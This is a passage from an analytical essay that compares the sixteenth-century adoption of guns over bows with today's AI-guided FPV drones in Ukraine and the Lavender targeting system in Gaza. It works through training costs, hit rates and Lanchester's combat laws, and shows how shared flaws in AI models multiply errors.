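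This silence about quick training is weaker evidence against Roberts than it first appears. Englishmen had grown up with bows, so a writer comparing the two weapons had little reason to ask how long a complete beginner would take to learn each. Barwick came closest to praising the gun for quick training. According to one reader of Bow vs. Musket, he claimed that a few months with an arquebus had made him as good a shot as the best lifelong archers in England. He also thought that a pikeman would be better trained in six days than a musketeer in sixty. Both remarks could be true if a gunner needed months to train but an archer needed years to match him.

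### The plan of 1567

The clearest evidence on cost is a plan the English government drew up in 1567 and then abandoned. It would have trained 4,000 harquebusiers for £16,656 a year, according to figures that Bow vs. Musket takes from Boynton. A year's training would have cost about 1,000 pence a man, or 125 days' wages for an ordinary man, who earned eight pence a day.

The gun was a small part of the expense. At the prices above, 1,000 pence would have bought ten harquebuses or four calivers. The powder can't have cost much either, since a hundred practice shots with a harquebus came to about 40 pence. Most of the money must have gone on people. The state had to pay each soldier for his time, pay his instructor, and often give cash prizes to the best shots. The planners hoped to recover some of the money by charging the public to watch.

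Archery had cost the crown almost nothing. The law required men to practise on Sundays and holidays with their own bows and arrows, and Smythe boasted that English archers had become excellent "without anie publique cost". The state could even make money by fining men who stayed away. A man who shot for half a day a week over ten years would have spent 260 days practising, about twice as many as the 1567 plan would have paid for a gunner to train, but the royal accounts did not include that time.

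The difference in cost therefore depended partly on who paid. In 1573 the government limited formal training to selected bands, and the remaining militiamen, many of them with bows, only had to attend occasional inspections. Fifty years later the Privy Council tried to have gunners train as archers once had, telling small groups to practise after evening prayer on Sundays and on holidays. For most of the sixteenth century, though, archers arrived already trained, while the government had to fund the training of gunners. Contrary to the usual explanation, the cost of training slowed the spread of guns in England.

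### Safe, useful and excellent

Much of the dispute comes from treating "trained" as a single standard. A soldier with a new weapon must first become safe to his own side, then do the enemy enough harm to justify his pay and rations. A few soldiers go on to become excellent. The bow and the matchlock required very different amounts of training to reach each level.

A beginner with a bow was safe almost at once, because a bad shot rarely hurt the man beside him, but a beginner with a matchlock became safe only by practising the loading steps until he could do them without thinking. He also had to learn to keep his place while files of men stepped forward, fired and walked to the rear, since one man in the wrong spot could block his comrades' fire.

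Once a gunner could load safely, however, he was close to being useful. Bow vs. Musket argues that muskets were harder to train for than bows, but calls them "far easier" to aim. Its author shoots both and says he is still more accurate with a musket after thousands of shots with bows. A gunner also needed less strength than an archer, who had to draw a bow strong enough to hurt someone at a distance. How long archers took to reach that point is uncertain, because nobody recorded how weak a bow could be and still be useful. Modern hunters practise for two or three months before the season, with much better bows.

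The two weapons differed most in how long a soldier could keep improving. An archer went on gaining strength and judgement of distance for years, while a musketeer's shooting stopped improving much sooner because a smoothbore ball swerved at random however well he aimed. Barwick's few months may well have been enough to reach that limit. So Roberts was probably right that a gunner could approach his best much sooner than an archer could, and Boynton and Eltis were right that a gunner with no training was worse than useless. Armies needed to know how long a recruit took to become useful, but there is no good measurement of this for either weapon.

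### Replacing losses

Training time matters most when an army is losing men. Suppose an army of 5,000 loses 10 percent of its men each month, mostly to sickness and desertion, and so needs 500 trained replacements a month. The number of men it must keep in training is the monthly loss multiplied by the months of training. If training takes 24 months, the army needs 12,000 trainees at any one time, compared with 1,000 if it takes two months.

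With the longer training, the army has to feed and house more than twice as many learners as soldiers. If archers really did need ten years of training from boyhood, there would be 60,000 learners, and no sixteenth-century army could have trained that many. The whole population had to train instead, and the English archery laws were meant to ensure this.

This arithmetic favours guns when a war is long, losses are heavy, and recruits have no experience of either weapon. It favours them much less in England, where archers were already trained. Suppose the country had 20,000 capable archers. An army of 5,000 could take 500 replacements a month from the other 15,000 for two and a half years without training anyone. Changing to guns meant giving up that reserve and paying to train a new one.

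But the reserve was shrinking. Hodgkins notes that a general muster in 1522 showed the number of skilled archers was already falling, and that fines and new shooting grounds failed to stop the decline. Farmers were turning cropland into pasture, which needed fewer men. Epidemics in the 1540s and 1550s killed many people, and richer commoners gave up archery because they saw it as a mark of low status. By the time Sir Roger Williams complained of how few bowmen could shoot strongly, replacing archers may have become as slow as the example suggests. So training time probably helps explain why England never returned to the bow, even if it does not explain why the government first paid for gunners.

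In most armies on the Continent, the gun replaced the crossbow, which did not take a lifetime of practice either. Allen and Leeson (2015), in *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption*, note that the longbow was cheap and easy to make but required a ruler to train many of his subjects, while the crossbow did not. A French or Italian captain who exchanged crossbows for arquebuses therefore reduced training little and, by the Dutch prices, perhaps saved little on equipment, but he gained the ball's much greater force. Low cost and quick training thus explain the adoption of guns least well in the armies that took them up first.

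### Machine-guided drones in Ukraine

The attack drones that Ukraine has fitted with terminal guidance resemble early guns in price and use more than any other battlefield AI does. They are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies using live video from a nose camera. Most carry an explosive and destroy themselves on impact.

Kateryna Bondar interviewed Ukrainian officers and manufacturers for the Center for Strategic and International Studies' March 2025 report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. One system she describes, made by the Kyiv company The Fourth Law, is a camera and a small computer board that bolt onto a standard drone. When the pilot sees a truck, for example, he flips a switch and a red square appears around it on his screen. One algorithm then follows the truck, another flies the drone, and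 a neural network (a program that has learned from examples) keeps redrawing the truck's outline.

Drones that lock on to a target and steer themselves can get past some kinds of jamming. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot flying by hand loses control during the final approach. A drone that locks on from further out can cross the jammed zone without the signal. A soldier who tested the guidance module told Le Monde that it could track a moving target from 400 metres, RBC-Ukraine reported in November 2025. By July 2026 its makers gave a lock-on distance of up to 1,000 metres and said the drone could follow a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour (DroneXL, 2026). The guidance also helps where a hill or building blocks the signal. It does not help if jamming cuts off the pilot before he has found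 a target, although some drones have a cruise setting that holds height, speed and direction until they are through the jammed area.

The guidance module is cheap. The Fourth Law's founder told CSIS that it cost $50 to $100, while Steckler's Carnegie Endowment paper, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), puts it at $300 a drone. Retail prices point towards the lower figure. Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* gives a price of 18,500 hryvnias, roughly $450, for a complete drone with guidance. A larger model with a thermal camera costs 48,000 hryvnias, and guidance adds about a tenth to the price, or around $100, according to RazomUA's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*.

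The low price is the main novelty. As Steckler points out, American missiles and aircraft have used terminal guidance and automatic target recognition for decades. These tasks suit cheap hardware because they are narrow and predictable. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, lists terminal guidance among the tasks that need little processing power or memory.

### Training a drone pilot

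FPV drones are difficult to fly by hand because the pilot controls pitch, roll, yaw and throttle separately, and the video can reach him two or three seconds late. CSIS reports that soldiers, who once needed extensive flying practice, can now learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* says new operators reportedly learn to use the AI module in about ten seconds.

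Ten seconds is clearly how long it takes to learn to use a switch. Half an hour may be how long a pilot needs to learn the guidance, since CSIS also reports that flying schools now teach both manual and guided flight, and the guided part usually takes less than a day. The pilot must still take off, navigate to the area, recognise an enemy vehicle on a poor video picture and bring the drone within range. Steckler found that every drone still needs at least one human pilot, often with a crew, and that most FPV drones are only as good as the person flying them.

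Guidance therefore does little to make a beginner safe, because someone still has to handle the explosive and tell Ukrainian vehicles from Russian ones. But it makes beginners useful much sooner, because they fail most often on the final approach. It may reduce the advantage of excellent pilots, although they can still choose where to strike. CSIS's interviewees expected a guided drone to hit a tank or a trench, but not necessarily the weak point where a hit would destroy it. If the radio link survives, a skilled pilot can correct the drone's course by hand in the last seconds.

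If a one-day course could turn a recruit into an operator, a force losing 500 operators a month would need about 17 recruits in training at any time. If the course took two months because recruits still had to learn to fly, the force would need 1,000, even if the drone could finish the attack alone. No institute has published a trial that puts complete beginners through both kinds of course, so a reduction in pilot training is plausible, but its size is unknown.

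### Hit rates and the cost of a hit

CSIS puts the success rate of drones at about 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it. Front-line operators estimate a success rate of 10 to 15 percent for most manual FPV missions and 30 to 50 percent for those flown by highly skilled pilots. Drones with autonomous navigation needed one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine.

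These figures are estimates by people CSIS interviewed, including manufacturers, and no public count of launches and hits supports them. Several sources, including Steckler, repeat CSIS's figures. The estimates also describe early use. In 2024 Ukraine bought only about 10,000 AI-guided drones out of nearly two million drones of all kinds, which is the 0.5 percent that Breaking Defense (2025) reports. Units that asked for the new equipment first may have had better pilots than average.

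The manufacturers' own claims have been lower. Smith (2026), in *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone*, reports a claim of two to four times the effectiveness of an ordinary drone, and RazomUA gives the same range. Early tests produced ten hits in ten launches, but a drone with a 75% hit rate would do that about one time in eighteen. According to a headline in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, the drones "can't hit moving trucks yet", which conflicts with the makers' claims about hitting vehicles moving at 80 kilometres an hour. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in August 2025 that AI was in use almost everywhere but could make mistakes.

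The average cost of a hit is the price of a drone divided by the share of drones that hit. The table's price of $500 for an ordinary FPV drone is an assumption, but it is consistent with Steckler's remark that most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

| Drone | Price | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided, most pilots | $500 | 10–20% | $2,500–5,000 |
| Unguided, highly skilled pilots | $500 | 30–50% | $1,000–1,700 |
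| Guided, $100 module | $600 | 70–80% | $750–860 |
| Guided, $300 module | $800 | 70–80% | $1,000–1,140 |
| Guided, $300 module, hit rate only doubles | $800 | 20–40% | $2,000–4,000 |

For an average pilot, the module pays for itself even at $300 and with the lowest hit rate its makers claim. A $100 module adds 20 percent to the drone's price, so it breaks even if it raises the hit rate from 15 to 18 percent. A $300 module breaks even at 24 percent. For the best pilots, the module saves little on drones, and at $300 it may save nothing. Guidance is therefore worth most to an army short of good pilots. CSIS describes Ukraine as such an army, with fewer people than Russia and less time to train them.

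These calculations leave out the warhead, the crew's pay and the danger to the crew. The guided drone has a further advantage because it needs fewer attempts, which gives Russian troops less time to find its crew. But crews may need a second drone to destroy a tank that the first only disabled, so destroying a target costs more than hitting it.

### The costs that move elsewhere

A Ukrainian brigade may pay less for a module than the module costs to develop and maintain, because investors who expect later sales can accept a low price now. The Fourth Law's chief executive told Scroll.media that the company's module had taken nearly two years of engineering. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding*, reports that venture capital funds and private investors from the European Union, the United States and Canada had backed the company.

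Engineering costs are fixed, so the cost per drone falls as more are built. A hypothetical $10 million in development costs would add $1,000 to each of 10,000 drones but $10 to each of a million. The company says it designed the module for production in hundreds of thousands a month. Ukraine's purchases in 2024 were far below that, although Bondar estimated that the military wanted guidance on about a million drones in 2025, at least half of those it bought. Ukrainian developers have also kept costs down by starting from free, openly published image-recognition software and by training small models on small sets of pictures.

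Software updates add to the cost. Software that recognises vehicles learns from examples, and the examples go out of date. Both armies use inflatable and plywood decoys, smoke and covers that hide heat. CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers had to keep retraining their target-recognition models on recent footage from the front. Somebody has to collect, sort and label that footage, then install the new software on drones already in the field. The Ministry of Defence supplies some of the data and lets companies train their models on it inside a protected military system, so the state bears part of this cost.

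In 1567 the main cost of a gunner was his training, which the army lost when it lost him. Terminal guidance puts some of a drone pilot's skill into software, which a company can copy onto the next drone at almost no cost. But updating that software costs money each time the enemy changes how its vehicles look, and Ukraine still has to train the people who find the targets.

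## Massing and doctrine

An army can make up for a poor weapon by fielding more of it. How many more it needs depends on how the two sides shoot at each other. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out the arithmetic for two simple cases in 1914. He was writing about aircraft, but military analysts have since applied his equations to most kinds of fighting.

### Lanchester's two laws

Suppose that A archers fight G gunners in the open, and that every man can pick out an enemy and aim at him. Let a stand for the number of gunners that one archer puts out of action per minute, and g for the number of archers that one gunner puts out of action per minute. If t is time in minutes, the two forces change at these rates:

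dA/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −aA

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides one equation by the other, which removes time and shows that aA² − gG² stays constant throughout the fight. The gunners run out of men first if this value is positive, and the archers do if it is negative. A force's strength under aimed fire is therefore its effectiveness per man multiplied by the square of its numbers. The numbers are squared because doubling the gunners doubles their shots and also spreads the archers' arrows over twice as many men.

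In area fire, men shoot at a piece of ground without choosing a target. As the enemy's numbers fall, more of the shots land where nobody is standing. If each force covers an area S, and a and g now stand for the area that one man's shots sweep in a minute, the rates become:

dA/dt = −gGA/S

dG/dt = −aAG/S

Now aA − gG stays constant, so strength is effectiveness multiplied by numbers rather than by numbers squared. A larger force still fires more shots, but it also gives the enemy more men to hit.

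Suppose a gunner is a quarter as effective as an archer, so that a = 4g. Under aimed fire, the two sides are equal when G² = 4A², or two gunners per archer. Under area fire, they are equal when G = 4A, or four gunners per archer. If 300 gunners fought 100 archers until one side was wiped out, the gunners would win under aimed fire with about 224 men left, but the archers would win under area fire with 25 left.

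Sir Roger Williams preferred 500 musketeers to 1,500 archers. If those forces were an even match, each musketeer would be worth three archers under the law for area fire and nine under the law for aimed fire.

Neither law describes a sixteenth-century battle exactly. The Graz tests suggest that a musketeer 100 metres away could aim at a formation but not at a man in it. Archers at long range also shot at whole formations. ACOUP estimates that at least half the space in a typical infantry formation was empty, or as much as three-quarters for arrows falling from a high arc. Both points favour the area-fire law. But soldiers in close order stepped forward to fill the gaps left by casualties, which kept the target as dense as before and brought the fight closer to the aimed-fire case.

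### How well the laws fit real battles

The best support for the aimed-fire law comes from Iwo Jima, the Pacific island that American forces took from Japan in 1945. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 analysis in which the law accounted for 99 percent of the variation in the data. But the area-fire law accounted for 90 percent, and a third formula, in which a force's losses depend on its own size, accounted for 94 percent. The daily records cover only the American side, over 36 days. Many smooth curves would fit them fairly well, so the battle is weak evidence for choosing one formula over the others.

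The laws fit other battles less well. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, tested them on daily figures from two of the largest land battles of the Second World War. None of the basic laws fitted well, and none fitted consistently better than the others. With suitable coefficients, they all gave about the same result. R. D. Fricker had already concluded in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) that neither law fitted the Ardennes data.

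Military historian Christopher Lawrence lists nine tests of Lanchester's equations on land warfare in the Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) and finds that none established the aimed-fire law. These tests are weaker evidence than their number suggests, since all nine used data his institute compiled and five covered Kursk. He also leaves out Iwo Jima. Still, he is right that Lanchester never expected the law to hold for all ground combat. Lanchester thought it suited ships and aircraft, which gunners target individually, and wrote that volleys fired at a position did not meet its conditions.

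MacKay finds the poor fit unsurprising. The aimed-fire law describes a continuous mêlée in which nobody manoeuvres, and armies in that situation seldom keep good daily records. Where good records exist, they usually combine many small engagements.

He also reports that the analyst D. S. Hartley tried to fit a more general formula to a range of battles. Hartley estimated that a force's strength grew with its numbers raised to the power of 0.7, which is slower than even the area-fire law allows. If so, gunners whose weapons were a quarter as effective as bows would have to outnumber archers about seven to one to match them. Other researchers have found very different exponents for different battles, and none of the data come from fights between archers and gunners. It is therefore unknown how far numbers made up for the early gun's faults, but this clearly depended on how commanders arranged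 the fighting.

### Ditches, pikes and shields

Both laws assume that every man keeps shooting. An arquebusier spent most of a battle reloading, when his empty gun and little or no armour left him vulnerable to any enemy who reached him. Commanders protected the gunners by putting something between them and the enemy.

On 28 April 1503, Gonzalo Fernández de Córdoba's Spanish army met a French army of about the same size, roughly 9,000 men, at Cerignola in southern Italy. Córdoba's men took up a position on a hillside, dug a ditch in front of it and piled the earth into a bank. He put gunners behind the bank and German pikemen behind the gunners. A pike was a spear several metres long, and a close block of pikemen could stop cavalry. Early in the battle the Spanish store of cannon powder exploded, so the gunners' arquebuses did most of the shooting.

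The French heavy cavalry charged and stopped at the ditch, within easy range. Arquebus fire killed their commander, the duke of Nemours. When Swiss pikemen attacked next, Córdoba moved his gunners to the sides and brought his own pikemen up to the bank, so that the Swiss faced pikes in front and gunfire from both flanks. The French lost some 2,000 men, and the Spanish perhaps 500.

Testi (2025), in *De Ceriñola a Tenochtitlan*, calls Cerignola the first victory that arquebusiers won in the Italian Wars, though he thinks the gunners were probably German mercenaries. Fabrizio Colonna, who fought there on the Spanish side, reportedly credited a small bank and a shallow ditch. His remark usefully qualifies the gunners' success, because they were shooting at men who could not reach them. At Bicocca, near Milan, in 1522, the Swiss again attacked a ditch and bank. The bank was so high that their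 pikes could barely touch the top, and Spanish gunners shot them down in the same way.

Gunners in open country had no bank to protect them, so pikemen did it instead. Arquebusiers stood in front of the block of pikes, in "sleeves" along its sides or at its corners. This protection reduced the army's firepower because the pikemen did not shoot. By MacKay's formula for mixed forces, an army in which half the men carry guns has half the shooting strength of an equally large army of gunners.

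Other kinds of cover also worked. At Pavia in 1525, Spanish arquebusiers spread out among trees, mud and irrigation channels, where French lancers could not easily catch them. In Mexico, during Hernán Cortés's war against the Aztecs, a swordsman with a shield stood beside each shooter to protect him from stones and arrows. Cortés wrote that foot soldiers and shield-bearers were of little use alone. According to Testi, shooters made up 8 percent of his infantry in 1519 and 23 percent in 1521, although these figures include crossbowmen as well as arquebusiers. His captains abandoned metal body armour as unsuited to Mexico, and Testi reasons that they would have abandoned the arquebus too if all it did was frighten people.

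### Firing by ranks

Volley fire means shooting together on command, either as a whole unit or in groups. In its best-known form, the countermarch, gunners lined up in as many as six ranks. The front rank fired and went to the back to reload, the next rank stepped up and fired, and so on until the first rank was ready again.

The drill did not increase the number of shots a unit could fire. If 300 men each take 30 seconds to reload, they fire at most 600 shots a minute, whether they shoot together every half minute or in six ranks of 50 every five seconds. But men in the rear of a deep formation cannot shoot safely past those in front, so taking turns at the front lets them all fire. It also keeps some of the unit's guns loaded at all times. If the whole unit fired and reloaded together, cavalry could cross the dangerous ground before it fired again, since a horse can gallop 100 metres in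 ten to fifteen seconds.

Chinese soldiers drilled this way with crossbows long before they had guns. ACOUP describes their crossbow countermarch, and the tradition goes back at least to the Tang dynasty, which ended in 907. General Qi Jiguang had described a version for arquebuses by 1560. He had come to respect the weapon after losing his first battles to Japanese pirates who carried it, according to translations quoted in Bow vs. Musket's *Chinese General Qi Jiguang Adopts Musketry* (2017). Qi wrote his books as manuals for training his own troops, so they are good evidence that he taught the drill but weaker evidence of how well his men performed it under attack.

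Histories of volley fire in Europe usually begin with a letter of December 1594, in which William Louis of Nassau sent his cousin Maurice a diagram of musketeers taking turns to fire. He had adapted the idea from ancient writers on drill, and the Dutch army then trained in it systematically. Other sources suggest that some troops fired in turns much earlier. A Spanish chronicle has Córdoba telling 800 German arquebusiers at Cerignola to fire 200 at a time, and the Italian historian Paolo Giovio described continuous fire by ranks at Bicocca. These writers wanted to tell a good story, so their accounts are weaker evidence than William Louis's letter, which is a commander's dated plan. The Dutch may have been the first Europeans to write the drill down and teach it to a whole army, even if others used it earlier.

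The evidence from Japan is weaker. At Nagashino in 1575, Oda Nobunaga and Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated the Takeda clan, which was known for its cavalry. In the traditional story, Nobunaga's 3,000 gunners stood behind wooden fences in three ranks and fired in turn. That story comes from Oze Hoan's colourful life of Nobunaga, written in the early seventeenth century. Ōta Gyūichi, who served Nobunaga and whose chronicle historians trust more, mentions about 1,000 gunners but does not mention ranks taking turns. Both writers put the gunners behind fences, so Nagashino is better evidence for field works, as at Cerignola, than for volley fire.

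### Why archers did not shoot in volleys

Bret Devereaux writes on his blog ACOUP that he knows of no clear case in an ancient or medieval source of archers drawing, waiting for an order and loosing together, as they do in films, although translators often use the word "volley" for something less organised. Archers had little reason to shoot on command, because a bow has no long reload for a volley drill to cover.

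An archer who held a war bow at full draw while waiting for an order would tire quickly, so archers drew and released in one movement.

A single volley also suited guns better than bows because each hit did so much damage. Some seventeenth-century units, including Scottish Highlanders and Swedish infantry, marched close to the enemy, fired once and charged while the survivors were still confused. Arrows disabled armoured men too slowly for this tactic. Crossbows took long enough to reload for volleys to make sense, and Chinese armies fired them that way, but nobody has found evidence that Europeans did.

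### Did doctrine come before adoption?

European armies mostly had guns before they developed the new ways of fighting that are usually used to help explain the gun's success. Town militias, the first buyers, needed little new doctrine because a wall already protected the gunner. Field armies had only begun to use arquebuses when a Spanish army lost to Swiss pikemen at Seminara in 1495. Cerignola came eight years later, and the Dutch letter almost a century after that. Commanders seem to have developed the doctrine to make up for the faults of a weapon they already had.

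China had the doctrine first. Its soldiers had practised the drill for centuries, and Qi applied it to guns soon after he adopted them. Yet the Ming dynasty as a whole remained uncertain about the arquebus, even after fighting the Japanese in Korea in the 1590s. The Koreans, who had suffered most from Japanese guns in that war, quickly made arquebusiers the core of their army. An existing drill was not enough to make a state adopt the gun, and defeat by an enemy with guns may have mattered more.

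New doctrine therefore does little to explain why European armies bought their first guns, but it is a good explanation for why they bought so many more. A thousand gunners were useful to a commander only if he knew how to protect them.

Armies have similarly begun using AI before settling doctrine for it. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, contrasts AI with Cold War weapons such as laser-guided bombs, which spent years in trials before becoming central to operations. India deployed Akashteer, an AI air-defence network, in 2024 before fully settling the procedures for using it. In a Pacific exercise, an American soldier paired a reconnaissance drone with an attack drone to improve targeting, without a directive or training for the tactic. NATO allies also have different rules for how confident a system must be before anyone acts on its output.

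Kreps treats this gap as a change from the recent past. It is a change from the Cold War, but a similar gap seems to have existed in the sixteenth century. The main difference is that the arquebus changed slowly while commanders learned how to use it, whereas updates to Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system, arrive within days. A procedure that suits one version may therefore not suit the next.

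### When many weapons fail together

Massing works against unreliability if the weapons fail independently. Suppose 100 arquebuses each misfire one time in five, independently of the others. On average 80 will fire. The standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is only 4, so the commander can plan on between 70 and 90 shots almost every time. The chance that all 100 misfire together is effectively zero.

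Suppose that 100 drones use the same model to recognise vehicles, and that on one day in five the enemy hides its vehicles in a way that defeats the model. The average is still 80 working drones per attack, but all 100 work on four days out of five and none work on the other day. This is a common-cause failure, and sending 200 drones would not prevent it.

Most real cases would fall between these extremes. The correlation, written ρ, measures how closely the failures are linked, from 0 when they are independent to 1 when all the weapons fail or work together. For n weapons, each with a chance p of failing, the standard deviation of the number that work is the square root of np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ). The formula also gives the number of independent weapons for which the proportion that work would be as predictable as it is for the n linked weapons.

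| 100 weapons, each failing one time in five | Average that work | Standard deviation | Independent weapons with the same predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures (ρ = 0) | 80 | 4 | 100 |
| Slightly linked failures (ρ = 0.1) | 80 | 13 | 9 |
| One shared flaw (ρ = 1) | 80 | 40 | 1 |

Even a weak correlation between failures removes most of the benefit of massing. Nobody has published a value of ρ for the drones used in Ukraine, so the middle row shows only how sensitive the result is to ρ.

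There is good reason to expect AI failures to be linked, because drones that carry the same version of a model share its weaknesses. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes one such weakness, "brittleness", a rapid loss of performance when a system meets conditions outside its training data, sometimes after a change that a person would think irrelevant. For example, a targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. If engineers keep adjusting a model to suit one setting, it may also get worse elsewhere without anyone noticing.

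Guns had common-cause failures too. A doctor at the battle of Fornovo in 1495 wrote that the handguns on both sides had no effect because rain had wet the powder. But the rain affected both armies, and neither controlled it. A decoy or a new camouflage pattern affects only the side whose software it fools, and the enemy can save it for an important attack. Once the enemy finds a trick that works, the failure rate rises from one in five to near 100 percent and stays there until engineers find the fault and update the drones.

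An army can reduce the risk by using models from several suppliers. That helps less if the suppliers start from the same free software and train on the same footage, as some Ukrainian firms do. Another safeguard for Ukraine's drones is that a pilot still chooses the target. He can recognise a decoy that the software would accept, and different pilots make different mistakes. Unguided drones or ordinary artillery in the attack would also cover for the guided drones when they failed, as pikemen did for arquebusiers.

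### Lavender and the multiplication of errors

Software that picks out the wrong person can lead to that person's death, whereas a gun that misfires does nothing. Using the software on a larger scale produces more wrong choices along with more right ones.

The Israeli system Lavender is the best-known example. According to *Lavender*, an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war in Gaza. Four of Abraham's six sources, all Israeli intelligence officers, gave that figure for one stage early in the war, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report reveals that Israel used AI to identify thousands of targets*.

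An extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) recounts that the officers knew the system made what they regarded as errors in about 10 percent of cases, and that some of the people it marked had only a loose connection to a militant group. Ten percent of 37,000 people is 3,700. At the same error rate, analysts who identified 370 people would have been wrong about 37 of them.

The figure of 3,700 is an inference. Ynet, an Israeli news site, reports that an intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and put its accuracy at 90 percent, after which the military approved its extensive use. With a sample of 200, for example, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way, which would put the number of wrong entries between roughly 2,200 and 5,200. The accuracy figure also depends on what the checkers counted as a militant, and it may have changed as the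 army applied the system to more people. The 3,700 is an estimate of wrong entries. The number of people killed by mistake also depends on how many entries led to strikes and how many errors the officers caught, though they reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each entry.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes most of this account. In its reply to the Guardian, it wrote that the system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It added that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians from each strike. The reply did not give an error rate.

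The two accounts could both be accurate because they partly concern different things. The IDF described what its rules required, while Abraham's sources described what officers did early in the war. If analysts checked every entry thoroughly, the 3,700 errors would mostly have slowed them down. If they approved entries almost automatically, as the sources said, they would have approved most of the errors too.

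*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research group, concedes that nobody can fully judge the reports without access to the systems. It still concludes that the army's use of AI has been more about speed than accuracy. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) covers four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza and finds that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

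Errors of this kind can also share a cause. If a system marks a man because his contacts resemble a militant's, it will mark other men with similar contacts, such as relatives or neighbours. The errors then fall repeatedly on the same kinds of people rather than at random across Gaza. Checking each name alone could miss this, because every case would look like an isolated mistake.

### Attacks by many drones

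Drones sent in large numbers can overwhelm a defence, an advantage of massing that Lanchester's laws leave out. Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School captured this effect in a 1995 model of missile fights at sea. In its simplest form, the number of hits is pN − d, where N is the number of weapons launched, p is the share that work, and d is the number that the defenders can shoot down.

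Suppose that 80 percent of the drones work and the defenders can stop 40 of the working ones. Doubling an attack from 60 drones to 120 then raises the number of hits from 8 to 56. But if the 120 drones arrive in groups of 20 and the defenders can reload between groups, none gets through.

MacKay gives a similar example for aimed fire. A force with twice the numbers beats an enemy three times as effective per man, but if the enemy can fight the larger force's two halves in turn, the enemy wins with nearly 60 percent of its men left. In much of the FPV fighting in Ukraine, drones attack one or two at a time, so their large total does not bring the advantage of fighting together.

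In Operation Spider's Web, in June 2025, Ukrainian agents hid drones in trucks, drove them close to Russian air bases and launched them at parked bombers. Kreps cites the attack as a case in which AI-assisted coordination of first-person-view (FPV) drones went from prototype to battlefield within one campaign. The Ukrainian government said it had used 117 drones, each with its own operator, so the attack relied on many people as well as on software.

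Massing long-range drones can lose its advantage when they all rely on the same signal. Russia sends Geran-2 drones at Ukrainian cities in large groups, and the drones depend partly on satellite navigation. Ukrainian transmitters broadcast false positions, which can send many drones off course at once, whether the group has ten or a hundred.

### Which uses tolerate errors

Using unreliable weapons in large numbers helps most when a failure wastes only the weapon. A guided drone that misses a tank in an empty field wastes a few hundred dollars, and the crew can see the miss and send another. In a town, the same drone may hit a house or a civilian's car instead. Unreliable weapons are therefore best suited to attacks on air bases, artillery positions and armoured columns away from civilians, provided that no single countermeasure can stop them all.

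Defence is more demanding. If 100 drones attack a power station and guns with AI sights stop 90, the defenders may still lose the station. An attacker can try again after a failed attack, but a defender whose sights all fail together may not get another chance. A gun that shoots at anything resembling a drone could also hit friendly aircraft, and adding more guns would increase that risk.

Many false alarms are tolerable in software that searches drone footage for possible targets if a person checks each one properly, though more alarms take more of the analyst's time. Without that check, the errors carry directly into decisions about whom to attack, and correct entries, however many, do not make up for a wrong one. Lists of people are the worst case because an officer cannot tell from a name that the system has made a mistake, and a strike cannot be undone.

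When a language model summarises intelligence for a whole headquarters, analysts who read the same faulty summary are likely to make the same mistake. If they each read the reports instead, they may make different mistakes, which their colleagues can correct.

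## Rivalry, rulers and learning through use

Any ruler with enough money could buy guns, but some states adopted them early and kept improving them while others fell behind. China invented the gun, yet by the sixteenth century both Chinese and European observers thought its weapons were worse than Europe's. Russian cavalrymen used bows until late in the seventeenth century, and the Ottoman army still had a corps of archers in the 1790s. The advantages of guns were available to everyone, so they do not explain these differences. Historians and economists have instead looked at the rulers, the enemies they faced and what they could afford.

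### Hoffman's tournament

Hoffman (2015), in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, treats the wars between European rulers as a tournament, a contest in which the winner takes a prize and the loser gets nothing. The prize, P, might be a province, a trade route or simply glory. A ruler who wants to compete first pays a fixed cost, b, for such things as tax offices and dockyards. He then chooses how much military effort, z, to make. Each unit of effort costs him c, which includes the political trouble of taxing his subjects. His chance of winning is his share of the total effort, so ruler 1 can expect to gain:

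Pz1/(z1 + z2) − c1z1 − b

He adds effort until one more unit costs as much as it adds to his expected prize. If Z stands for the total effort, z1 + z2, he stops when Pz2/Z² = c1. Ruler 2 stops when Pz1/Z² = c2. Adding the two equations gives P/Z = c1 + c2, and therefore:

Z = P/(c1 + c2)

Suppose the prize is worth 100. The table shows what happens when both rulers have low costs, when both have high costs, and when one has a clear advantage.

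| | Both costs 1 | Both costs 4 | Costs 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 50 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Effort of each ruler | 25 and 25 | 6.25 and 6.25 | 18.75 and 6.25 |
| Chance of winning | 50% each | 50% each | 75% and 25% |
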